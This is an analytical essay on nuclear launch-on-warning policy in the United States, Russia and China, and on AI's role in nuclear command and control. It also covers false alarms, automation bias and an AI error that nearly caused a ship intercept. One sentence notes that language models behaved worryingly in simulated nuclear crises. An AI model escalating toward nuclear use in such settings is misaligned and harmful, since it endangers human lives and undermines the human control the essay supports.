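The option entered the American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), on October 1, 1979, about two years earlier than the review had proposed. It used only Minuteman missiles. A week later William Odom, an Army officer and military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to ask for its removal. The Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that five days earlier he had received what he called a "chilling" 4 a.m. phone call about a missile launch that proved to be a false alarm.

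Odom (1979), in *Launch From Under Attack*, gave four reasons:

1. The warning system was "just not good enough" to tell the government that its ICBMs were under attack. An enemy would probably also attack and disable it.
2. The plan directed the missiles at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets. Odom could not see what that would achieve except a major Soviet response.
3. If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the explosions from the first would destroy many of the warheads in the second, an effect known as fratricide.
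4. News of the option might leak. The United States said its aim was to control escalation, and the change would look like an admission that it was strategically inferior.

The second reason, which Odom saw, is that the American reply could waste its warheads on empty silos. This is awkward for supporters of a quick launch, who had said the same of a Soviet attack. Garwin, who favored the option for its deterrent value, made a similar point in a 1987 interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. Soviet leaders who had struck first would have their remaining missiles ready and could fire them as soon as they saw the Americans launch, long before an ICBM could cross the Arctic.

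A quick launch might therefore save American missiles without destroying many Soviet ones. The remaining targets would include factories and fixed bases, which would still be there the next day, so hitting them within half an hour would bring little military benefit. The main reason to launch quickly is that American silos are vulnerable.

Odom wanted Brzezinski to ask Brown to withdraw the option. The Archive thinks the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski. In 1980 a presidential directive, PD-59, stated that launching on warning was not American policy, but called for prepared options that would make it possible.

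During the 1980s, planners expanded the option from a limited strike into one of the plan's major attacks by adding bombers and submarine missiles to the Minutemen. According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command had persuaded Brown that ICBMs alone could not achieve the plan's objectives. The expansion defeated the purpose of the 1978 recommendation, which was to give the president a smaller option. It also put submarine missiles, which could have been held back, into an attack designed around ICBMs that had to be launched quickly. In a 1981 study, the Pentagon doubted that the command links would last long enough for anyone to order the attack.

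General George Lee Butler, who ran Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, later said, as quoted by von Hippel, that planners had orders to destroy 80 percent of the enemy's nuclear forces and found that they could not guarantee this if the president rode out an attack. So they built a process that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived.

Butler recalled this in 1998, after he had become a critic of nuclear weapons, but he had commanded the planners he described. In NSDD 13, the president had directed the country not to rely on launching early, but if Butler was right, the planners could not guarantee the required damage without an early launch. This is the best evidence against the middle view, because it suggests that a government that keeps the option may come to depend on it without deciding to.

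The danger that had justified the temporary measure also turned out to be smaller than officials feared. Von Hippel cites the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet missile expert, which indicate that in 1991 Soviet ICBMs were still not accurate enough to destroy American silos on the scale predicted. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, published in Scientific American in 1983, had already argued that estimates of the vulnerability were exaggerated. The Pentagon never built the MX shelters. It put 50 of the missiles into existing Minuteman silos and kept the launch option.

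### American policy and the new silo missiles

Presidents since then have disliked the option but kept it. George W. Bush said as a candidate in 2000 that keeping so many weapons on high alert could create "unacceptable risks" of accidental launch. Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launching under attack in nuclear planning. Neither changed the posture, perhaps to avoid a fight with the Pentagon, the Archive suggests. Bush also faced a legal obstacle, because since 1996 Congress had barred presidents from taking the missiles off alert on their own authority.

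In 1994 Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, asked the officials reviewing nuclear policy to consider eliminating land-based ICBMs. A group of generals reprimanded him, and someone leaked a letter of protest to the Senate. Carter dropped the subject and did not raise it again, even after he became secretary of defense two decades later.

The Obama administration reduced the number of warheads on each Minuteman from three to one. An attacker would then have to use, on average, more than one warhead to destroy each American one, which makes the silos a less attractive target and gives the president less reason to hurry. In 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for a plan to put warheads back on the missiles more quickly.

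The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* restated the middle view in terms close to Reagan's. The United States kept the ability to launch during an attack, but did "not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response." Its forces were arranged to withstand an initial attack. Von Hippel thinks this would help a president who knew the nuclear debate well to resist pressure for an early launch, but would not help a president who knew it less well.

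Defenders of the posture say critics misdescribe it. A commentary in Warrior Maven cites Robert Bell, an official in the Clinton White House, who said the United States did not have a launch-on-warning strategy and never had. The commentary adds that a president would consider an early launch only in the least likely case, a massive missile attack. This does not contradict what Butler described, because a government can have no policy of launching early and still have procedures that push a president towards it.

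The question has become more pressing because the United States is replacing its Minuteman missiles. Their successor, Sentinel, will also sit in silos, and von Hippel wrote in 2024 that deployment would begin around 2030. The Trump administration's 2018 posture review defended silo missiles by arguing that destroying them would take hundreds of accurate, powerful warheads, which only Russia had. Dodge (2025), in an essay that won a Strategic Command prize, describes ICBMs as a key part of the nuclear forces since the 1960s but acknowledges that the Minuteman III is old.

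None of this requires the president to launch the missiles early. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT simulated Russian attacks on the silos and found that 100 to 200 of the 400 missiles would survive. They propose dropping the option to launch under attack and reinstating it if the forces became truly vulnerable. They argue that a president facing a real attack would retaliate anyway, so the option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. Their argument depends on the survival estimate and on someone still being able to order retaliation after the attack.

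William Perry, a secretary of defense under Clinton, went further and called for eliminating the silo missiles because they could "trigger an accidental nuclear war." A Carnegie Endowment study (2022) compared alternatives for the future ICBM force and listed reducing the risks of launching under attack among the issues. Whether the country should have ICBMs at all was outside the study's scope.

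Von Hippel also points out that controllers could undo a mistaken launch if the missile carried explosive charges to destroy it in flight. Test missiles carry them in case they go off course. Nuclear-armed missiles don't, because an enemy might obtain the code that sets off the charges. Von Hippel thinks the government could make that risk infinitesimal. If so, adding the charges would give a president a few more minutes to discover an error, while they could still stop the missile.

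### Russia

Russia has been more open about the option. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Vladimir Dvorkin (2015), a retired major general, described how its leadership would decide to launch on warning. Satellites detect where missiles have taken off and roughly how many there are. Radars along the border then calculate where the warheads are heading, and the leadership decides only after receiving this information. Russia's last early-warning satellites had failed a year before Dvorkin wrote this. He thought the leadership would still have the information it needed to decide, because the radars still worked.

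In June 2020 Russia published its nuclear deterrence policy for the first time. The *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* listed the conditions under which the president could use nuclear weapons. One condition was receiving "reliable data" that someone had launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies. The president could respond before the missiles landed, and the text did not require them to carry nuclear warheads. Another condition was an attack on government or military sites that Russia would need to retaliate.

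A revised version in November 2024 kept both conditions and added another. Russia may now also consider using nuclear weapons if it has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that have crossed its border. Many of these usually carry conventional explosives, so the new condition allows Russia to answer a non-nuclear air raid with nuclear weapons before the raid reaches its targets.

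Both texts describe when the president may use nuclear weapons but never require him to, and they leave the decision to him. Russia has thus also chosen deliberate uncertainty, but it advertises its option to launch early, while American officials downplay theirs.

Dvorkin wanted both Russia and the United States to give the option up. Each had some nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could strike back, so he thought deterrence would be unaffected. Nobody could yet verify such a promise, but the two countries had already made an unverifiable promise not to aim missiles at each other. Dvorkin was especially worried about decisions made under stress during a political crisis. The 2024 revision, issued during the war in Ukraine, went in the opposite direction.

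### China

For decades, China kept a small nuclear force and planned to retaliate after an attack. The Pentagon now believes China is moving towards launching on warning. Its annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025 and quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, says China "probably made progress" in 2024 on what China calls early warning counterstrike, which the report compares to launch on warning. The report expects China to keep refining and training for it for the rest of the decade.

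According to the report, as covered by The Washington Times (2025), China's satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and a command center gets the warning after three or four minutes. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as a sign that they could rapidly launch many missiles from silos. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with DF-31 missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The Pentagon estimates that China's total stockpile is in the low 600s of warheads and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

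The evidence for the equipment is better than the evidence about how China would use it. Satellites and missile tests can be observed, but the Pentagon infers the purpose of the loaded silos and describes it as "very likely." *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) explains that the Pentagon's report is shorter than earlier editions because it concentrates on new information instead of repeating old assessments. Erickson (2025), discussing the nuclear findings, sees early warning counterstrike as one of several capabilities that would give Beijing more flexible options. The Edge Singapore reported that Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, did not discuss the details when asked and accused Washington of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own arsenal.

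If the Pentagon is right, China has created an avoidable problem for itself. Missiles in the new silo fields can't scatter in a crisis the way truck-mounted missiles can, and American planners know where the fields are. So China now has the same reason to launch early that worried the Pentagon in 1978.

The reported figures are not evidence that China needs software to make the decision. If the alert reaches a command center four minutes after an American ICBM takes off, about 26 minutes of a half-hour flight remain to assess the attack, decide and launch. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave far less time.

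## The case for waiting until after the attack

Until its recent changes, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. Supporters of waiting think every nuclear power should plan this way. They argue that an attacker who is sure to lose its cities has little reason to care whether it loses them in half an hour or three days later, so retaliation need not be fast. It does have to be certain, which is difficult to ensure.

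### Striking second

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) is the classic statement of the problem. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, was answering commentators who thought a few hydrogen bombs were enough to deter anyone. One of them, Richard Rovere, had written that if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the United States had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still appeal only to "an insane adventurer." Wohlstetter objected that Rovere assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack would be about one in a million.

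To deter an attack, Wohlstetter wrote, a country must be able to "strike second," and a force that can do so has to clear six hurdles. It must be able to:

1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory;
5. get past the enemy's fighters and missile defenses;
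6. destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Clearing five of the hurdles is not enough. The attacker can also watch the force for years, find the hurdle where it is weakest, and choose when to strike.

Wohlstetter judged that bombers waiting on the ground would do badly at the second hurdle if the attack came from missiles launched at sea. Minuteman missiles, spread out in shelters, would do well, and so would Polaris missiles on hidden submarines. But Polaris had "severe problems" at the third hurdle, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centers. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* turned this into a general rule that the system of control must be able to survive the attack it is supposed to deter.

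Buying more weapons was a poor substitute for protecting them. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a single enemy missile costing sixteen million dollars could destroy it on the ground. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air Force Magazine's response to the article, agreed that deterrence depends on what a country would have left after the first strike, but concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming."

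Wohlstetter also doubted that leaders would use missiles as quickly as the machinery allowed. Because nobody can recall a missile, leaders would need much clearer evidence to fire one than to send up bombers, and they would be less likely to do it at all. Some opponents of missile defense later proposed launching on warning instead. Wohlstetter objected that this would "increase the nightmare possibility of nuclear war by mistake" (Ford, 2010, *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*). In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling made the same connection between surviving an attack and being able to wait. He wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory."

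According to von Hippel, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on 41 submarines a decade after Sputnik. When more accurate American missiles later put Soviet and Chinese silos at risk, both countries moved a large share of their ICBMs onto mobile launchers. Hardening, hiding and moving missiles help with the second hurdle but not the third.

### What speed buys

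Most of Wohlstetter's hurdles can be turned into a sum:

**expected retaliation = the total, over all types of launcher, of warheads deployed × share surviving × chance the order arrives × reliability × share penetrating defenses**

The result is the average number of warheads that would arrive. It leaves out the sixth hurdle, which can matter a good deal. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but that strong shelters would raise the number needed to about 60.

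Public estimates exist for the first factor. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that in January 2026 the United States had 400 warheads on silo missiles, about 970 on submarines and about 300 at bomber bases. The official treaty count for September 2022, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (2026), was similar for missiles, with 396 warheads in silos and 981 on submarines.

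The share surviving depends on how much warning there is. Suppose the attack is a complete surprise and destroys every silo, every bomber base and every submarine in port. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimate that eight to ten submarines are usually at sea, with an average of about 90 warheads each. Taking the lower number, 720 warheads survive. Reliability and penetration are assumptions here, set at 90 percent each for every missile. If the order is certain to arrive, the two cases are:

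- **Silos destroyed:** 720 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 583 warheads.
- **Silo missiles launched in time:** 583 + (400 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 583 + 324 = 907 warheads.

Launching before the attack lands, rather than after, therefore adds 324 warheads to the retaliation, a little over a third of the 907 total. It is hard to imagine a leader who would be deterred by 907 nuclear explosions but not by 583.

Losing every silo is also a harsh assumption. In their simulations for War on the Rocks, Montoya and Kemp assumed that no Russian missile would malfunction, but about 205 American missiles still survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 when it fired every ballistic missile it had deployed. Adding those survivors to the first case reduces the number of warheads gained by deciding quickly to between 158 and 241.

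Waiting may even make more weapons available, because it gives more submarines time to get ready. Kristensen and colleagues think that only four or five of the submarines at sea are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and that the others would need hours or days to reach full alert.

The chance that the order arrives works differently from the other factors. A missile that breaks down takes only its own warheads with it, but every crew depends on the same order. If nobody can send it, the total is zero, however many submarines survive. The next table changes only that factor:

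| Chance that the order arrives | Silos destroyed | Silo missiles launched in time | What speed buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 583 | 907 | 324 |
| 80% | 467 | 726 | 259 |
| 50% | 292 | 454 | 162 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A country that waits and has an 80 percent chance of getting its order out can expect to deliver slightly more warheads than one that launches quickly with a 50 percent chance. These averages understate the danger of unreliable communication links. An average of 292 warheads here means equal chances of delivering 583 and delivering none, and a reckless attacker might gamble that none will arrive.

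Each row uses the same chance before and after the attack, but the two probably differ. An early order travels over undamaged links, but only if someone can reach the president, who must then decide within minutes. A late order has no such deadline, but the links may be gone. If they were certain to fail when the first warheads landed, only an early order could get through, and the gain from ordering early would be all 907 warheads instead of 324. Whether a country can wait therefore depends more on its communications than on its silos.

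### Forces built to wait

The American submarines come closest to what Wohlstetter wanted at the second hurdle. There are 14, and their patrols average 77 days, though one lasted 140 days in 2014. Their missiles can fly more than 12,000 kilometers, which gives the submarines a large area of ocean to hide in. However, the first replacement submarine is 17 months late, and Kristensen and colleagues expect the number of operational boats to fall below twelve for about three years if the Navy extends the life of only one old boat. On the assumptions above, each boat missing from the patrols would reduce the total by about 73 warheads.

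Britain relies on submarines alone. It has four and always keeps one at sea, with about 40 warheads, according to Kristensen and Korda. Since 1998 the British government has said that the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire, compared with a few minutes during the Cold War. Kristensen and Korda still count some British warheads among those on high alert, so the longer notice may reflect procedure more than a physical obstacle to launching. Britain can accept the delay because the submarine at sea is hidden.

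On the same assumptions, the British boat would deliver about 32 warheads. But if an enemy found and sank that one boat, Britain might have nothing to retaliate with, and a faster decision in London would help only if it came before the sinking.

China went further and for decades kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, with procedures for joining them in a crisis. It also promised, and still promises, never to use nuclear weapons first. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, nearly all of them normally in storage. They put perhaps 34 on missiles but call this figure very uncertain. Despite the recent shift towards launching on warning, most of the Chinese arsenal could not be used within half an hour.

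China's history is evidence that a nuclear power can survive for decades without being able to launch quickly, even when its rivals have far larger arsenals. It is weaker evidence that China could have retaliated after an attack, because nobody attacked its nuclear force. To retaliate, a country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles also has to protect the storage sites, the missiles and the roads between them.

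### Proposals to plan for riding out an attack

Ford, who made one of the more careful proposals, distinguishes the risk of deliberate nuclear use from the risk of use by accident or mistake. Disarmament campaigners often want to "de-alert" missiles by adding a physical delay of hours or days before launch. Ford accepts that this would reduce the risk of accidents. But in a crisis, both sides might race to make their missiles ready again, and whichever finished first could be tempted to attack.

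Ford would leave the missiles as they are and make sure the command system could survive an attack. A president who knew it would still work afterward would not have to decide whether to launch as soon as a warning came in. An attacker would also be more certain of retaliation, so the change would reduce both the risk of a hasty launch and the risk of an attack. Ford also favored missile defenses, partly because a leader who sees what looks like one or two incoming missiles could try to shoot them down and wait.

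Blair had argued that riding out an attack was not a real option for either superpower. He estimated that in the early 1970s, at least twice as many American weapons would have survived an attack as anyone could still have controlled. Applying that ratio to today's sum would reduce the 583 warheads to 292 or fewer. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, conceded in 1983 that earlier planning had been "blind to command and control" issues. The Reagan administration set out to build links that could last through a long nuclear war, but Blair thought the improvements never went far enough.

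In the early 1980s, the analysts Desmond Ball and John Steinbruner doubted that any command system could survive a large attack. The U.S. government had already abandoned Sanguine, a planned network of buried antennas for sending messages to submarines, because the Soviets were adding warheads to their missiles and seemed able to destroy any such system.

Ford replied that the arsenals had shrunk. He was writing when the New START treaty was about to limit each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. With fewer warheads, an attacker might no longer be able to destroy every command post and antenna, and riding out an attack could become credible "arguably for the first time in decades."

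That reasoning has been less secure since the treaty limits ended in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues point out that both countries could load several hundred stored warheads onto their missiles. Even so, the arsenals would remain far smaller than at the end of the Cold War, when, by von Hippel's count, each side had about 10,000 warheads on long-range ballistic missiles. Ford's case also depends on how much protection the government buys. In its 2010 posture review, the Obama administration promised to strengthen the command system to "maximize Presidential decision time", but Ford saw no clear commitment to riding out an attack.

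Ford would let the United States keep its option to launch on warning. Others want it to plan on riding out an attack before responding. Blair called for "an unmistakably second-strike posture", and Montoya and Kemp would drop the launch-on-warning option. Von Hippel wants no missile launched until the government has established that a nuclear attack took place and has worked out which response is least likely to lead to a wider war. He would rely on submarines and, in a crisis, on bombers kept ready to take off.

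He thinks the present system has the opposite priority. Any of five underground launch centers or an aircraft can fire a given Minuteman, so the missile would very likely launch if ordered. Nothing comparable exists to stop a missile launched by mistake.

### What waiting costs

The most obvious objection is that a president who waits lets millions of people die before responding. A quick launch would not save them, since it cannot stop warheads already in flight. But an attacker might still doubt that the survivors would retaliate, because with their country in ruins, they might see no point in killing millions more.

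An adversary might also doubt that any president would ever launch quickly. Ford cites Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, who warned against relying only on an instant decision for this reason. A president who waits until nuclear weapons have exploded at least knows that the attack is real.

The president may also be dead. In its 1978 study, the Pentagon worried that a quick launch left only minutes to transfer authority to a successor. Waiting allows more time to find one, but the attack may have killed most of the candidates and cut off communication with the rest. A country that plans to wait therefore needs a line of succession that works after the capital is destroyed, or some arrangement made beforehand, such as the British letters of last resort or the Soviet Perimeter system.

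Military planners object to waiting for a different reason. Missiles lost in their silos cannot destroy the weapons the enemy has held back, so waiting could expose the country to a worse second wave. This concern helped push the planners General Butler described towards an early launch.

Montoya and Kemp tested this by counting targets. They assume Russia's nuclear forces present 138 targets, 126 of them silos. With two warheads per aim point and two aim points per base, hitting them all would take 300 of the 400 American silo missiles and leave 100 for everything else. If Russia had fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, the 300 would have nothing useful to hit. The 102 American missiles that survived the attack would be enough for the remaining targets.

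The calculation gives less support for waiting if the attack is smaller. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has nearly 1,600 warheads on ballistic missiles. If it aimed only one at each American silo, it would use about 400. Many Russian silos might still be loaded, and the 205 surviving American missiles would be too few to cover them as planned. American submarines could make up the shortfall, since their missiles are accurate enough to threaten silos. But Russia could launch the rest of its missiles while the president waited, or as soon as it saw an American launch.

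The United States had reason to doubt that it could limit the damage at all. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls that as an Air Force general he led a study for Harold Brown. The study covered offensive weapons, air and missile defenses, warning systems and fallout shelters, and concluded that the Soviets could overcome any of these investments with a larger attack that cost them less. The finding helped shift American policy towards a secure second strike.

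Allies have their own reasons to worry about delay. Wohlstetter wrote that in 1958 European governments feared Soviet missiles had left the United States unable or unwilling to retaliate for an attack on them. Washington responded by offering to base Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. He thought the sight of these missiles would be reassuring, but that they would be hard to protect because they would be within easy reach of Soviet forces. Joint control would also slow their launch, because two governments would have to agree that the evidence was good enough to act on.

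A nuclear attack on an ally might not threaten the American silos, in which case the president would have no missiles to save by launching early. The ally needs to know whether the president would retaliate at all, especially if doing so would bring an attack on American cities. Doubt about this has returned in Europe. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that their nuclear forces "can be coordinated", amid what Kristensen and Korda describe as uncertainty about American commitments under President Trump. Launching the Minuteman missiles sooner would not remove that uncertainty.

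## The case for AI that informs people but does not decide

Whether a president launches quickly or waits, someone first has to work out what is happening and what the options are. Most nuclear-armed states require a person to authorize the use of nuclear weapons but already let software help with the earlier steps, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a 2024 conference that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (*AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

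Some of this software is old, such as the fixed rules that early-warning systems use to detect a missile launch. Supporters therefore object when people shorten their position to "no AI in nuclear command." In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire calls that version "profoundly wrong" and points to the wording of the National Security Commission on AI's 2021 recommendation to restrict AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. He thinks AI has to be present throughout the rest of the system.

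### How many minutes software could return

The best argument for this position is that faster processing leaves the leader more time to think. Blair allowed warning crews three minutes to assess the first data, and the table shows how many minutes the president would have if software shortened that step and nothing else changed.

| Time taken to assess the warning | ICBM, after radar confirmation | Submarine-launched missile |
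|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, as now | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 minute | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| None | 14.5 | 6.5 |

Three more minutes is a modest gain against an ICBM, but against a missile from a nearby submarine it nearly doubles the president's time, to 6.5 minutes. That time still has to cover getting the advisers onto a call. Software can shorten little else before the decision. The briefing already takes only half a minute, and machine learning does not let anyone violate the laws of physics, as Lin (2025) notes in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, so it cannot make a warhead rise above a radar's horizon any sooner.

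Acting without waiting for the radars would save much more time. Radars detect an ICBM at about minute ten, while satellite data arrive by minute three, so a president who trusted a program's reading of the satellite data alone would gain about seven minutes. But the president would lose the independent check that protects against a satellite fault. The more a government trusts its software, the more tempted it will be to skip that check.

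### Sensors and warnings

Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a system at the North American air defense command that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data used to sit in separate systems, so nobody could see it all together. Operators can now assess threats faster. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans further technology to find connections that analysts might miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data.

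A single picture can hide a disagreement between its sources. If the satellites show a missile and the radars show nothing, that conflict may be the most useful thing an officer could know. A program that resolves it and displays only "attack, high confidence" saves the officer time but leaves out the reason for doubt.

Software could also make checking a warning faster and more accurate. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi thinks finding broken sensors would be especially valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

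A second check adds less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that crews examine one suspicious event a day and that software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for an attack. The software would give a false warning about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack were one in 200 each year, and the software detected every real attack, only about 12 percent of its warnings would be real.

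A second sensor, with a separate check that lets through one false alarm in a hundred, would cut false warnings to about one every 2,700 years, and 93 percent of attack warnings would be real. But if one program reads both sensors and mistakes the same unfamiliar event for an attack both times, the share of real warnings falls back to 12 percent. A government that wanted accuracy would therefore keep the checks separate, which is harder once it has merged the data.

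Unfamiliar events are also most likely in a crisis, when the warning matters most. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Years of peacetime training data include few days when both sides had dispersed their forces and were jamming each other's radars. Agahi says that judging the purpose of a launch, even one detected correctly, requires political and military context that the software may lack.

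### Maintenance, options and simulations

By spotting a failing radio or generator before it breaks, software that predicts faults could raise the chance that the president's order arrives. It gives the president no extra minutes, but for a country that plans to wait, those matter less than whether the order arrives. On the assumptions used earlier, with every silo destroyed, raising the chance of arrival from 80 to 90 percent would add 58 warheads to the expected retaliation.

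More than 60 specialists met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss such uses. The report of that meeting, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists maintenance among the lower-risk applications. However, a program trained on ordinary wear may be no help with equipment damaged by a nuclear explosion, and a database of every weak point in the command system would be valuable to a hacker.

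Using AI to prepare options could save the most time, because devising a new strike plan in a crisis takes hours or days. Mishra and Reiner expect future military systems to generate and compare several courses of action in seconds. This would help a president facing a limited attack in a regional war, but it would do little in a half-hour missile attack because planners have already written the options.

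Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that commanders under pressure will receive menus of options generated by machines that leave out creative solutions. Slovic and Lin's *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) describes an experiment suggesting that the menu can change what people choose. Researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no more American troops killed. The strike was supported by 31.6 percent of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent of those who read that it would kill two million.

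The researchers then showed everyone both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but combined support for the two rose to 40 percent. Killing 100,000 people apparently looked moderate next to killing two million. The participants were members of the public choosing whether to start a nuclear war, no AI was involved, and they had already answered once before seeing both options. The result is still a warning to anyone designing software that offers a president more choices, because support for a nuclear strike rose even though every casualty figure was accurate.

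Simulating escalation means estimating how an adversary would react to each option. A simulation might show a president that a "limited" strike was likely to bring a large reply. But nobody has data from a war between two nuclear powers, so the result depends heavily on what the programmers assumed or what text the model was trained on. Language models have also behaved in worrying ways in simulated crises. A planner with weeks to vary the assumptions could learn something from such a tool, but a president with six minutes would only have time to read the result.

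### What governments have promised

Britain said in 2022 that it would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. That summer the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions.

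The understanding between Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." That wording would allow a program to draft the only option a president saw, provided the president approved that option. The 2022 wording would also require a person to be involved in the drafting, because the draft informs the decision. None of the texts specifies how much involvement is enough.

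The 2024 statement is also not a treaty. A speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion would not even call it an agreement, describing it only as evidence that both countries "share the same intent," and noted that each keeps its military use of AI secret. Scharre and Depp, two defense analysts who had argued for such a statement, call it "a valuable first step" in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). When asked in June 2026 how other nuclear powers had progressed, they described the progress as modest and gave the statement as their example.

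Congress has written a version of the principle into law. The defense act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy. A stricter 2023 bill, whose sponsors included Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

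The promise remained in place after the change of president. In its 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, Strategic Command repeated the sentence from the 2022 review and added that AI would "remain subordinate" to human authority. The command also said that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and needed data scientists to bring it into nuclear systems. The 2018 posture review did not mention AI directly. At the command's Deterrence Symposium, Admiral Correll, Cotton's successor, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's tasks, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

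These plans may be moving slowly. Scharre and Depp say nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" while the Pentagon adopts AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The only progress they cite inside NC3 is in cybersecurity.

Russia is the largest gap because it has not joined the American, British and French promise, though its published doctrine leaves nuclear use to the president. Until January 2025 it refused to discuss any measures to reduce nuclear risk, including those on AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine, according to the Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*. Chatham House suggests that governments unwilling to sign a joint text could each declare that they do not intend to use AI in launch decisions.

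Even if a promise is sincere, there must be some way to test the software behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports from an April 2025 workshop of policy, military and technology specialists that no existing framework credibly covers certifying AI in military systems, "much less for NC3." Participants also found that governments lacked shared definitions and that seeing how decision tools perform under stress would require purpose-built war games. The institute planned to deliver its final recommendations by late 2026.

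### When the person can only approve

Critics of this position mostly accept that a person must decide, but they doubt the rule will have much effect in practice, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error nearly led the American military to intercept a Chinese ship. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes what four people told CNN about the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board before officials looked at the underlying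 intelligence and called off the operation.

People caught the mistake, so the episode partly supports keeping them in charge. But they caught it by checking the original material, which they had time to do because a ship moves slowly. A warning crew with three minutes may have neither the time to check nor access to the original material. The report's familiar format also made the error harder to notice.

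A military crew with little time to decide can make a fatal mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

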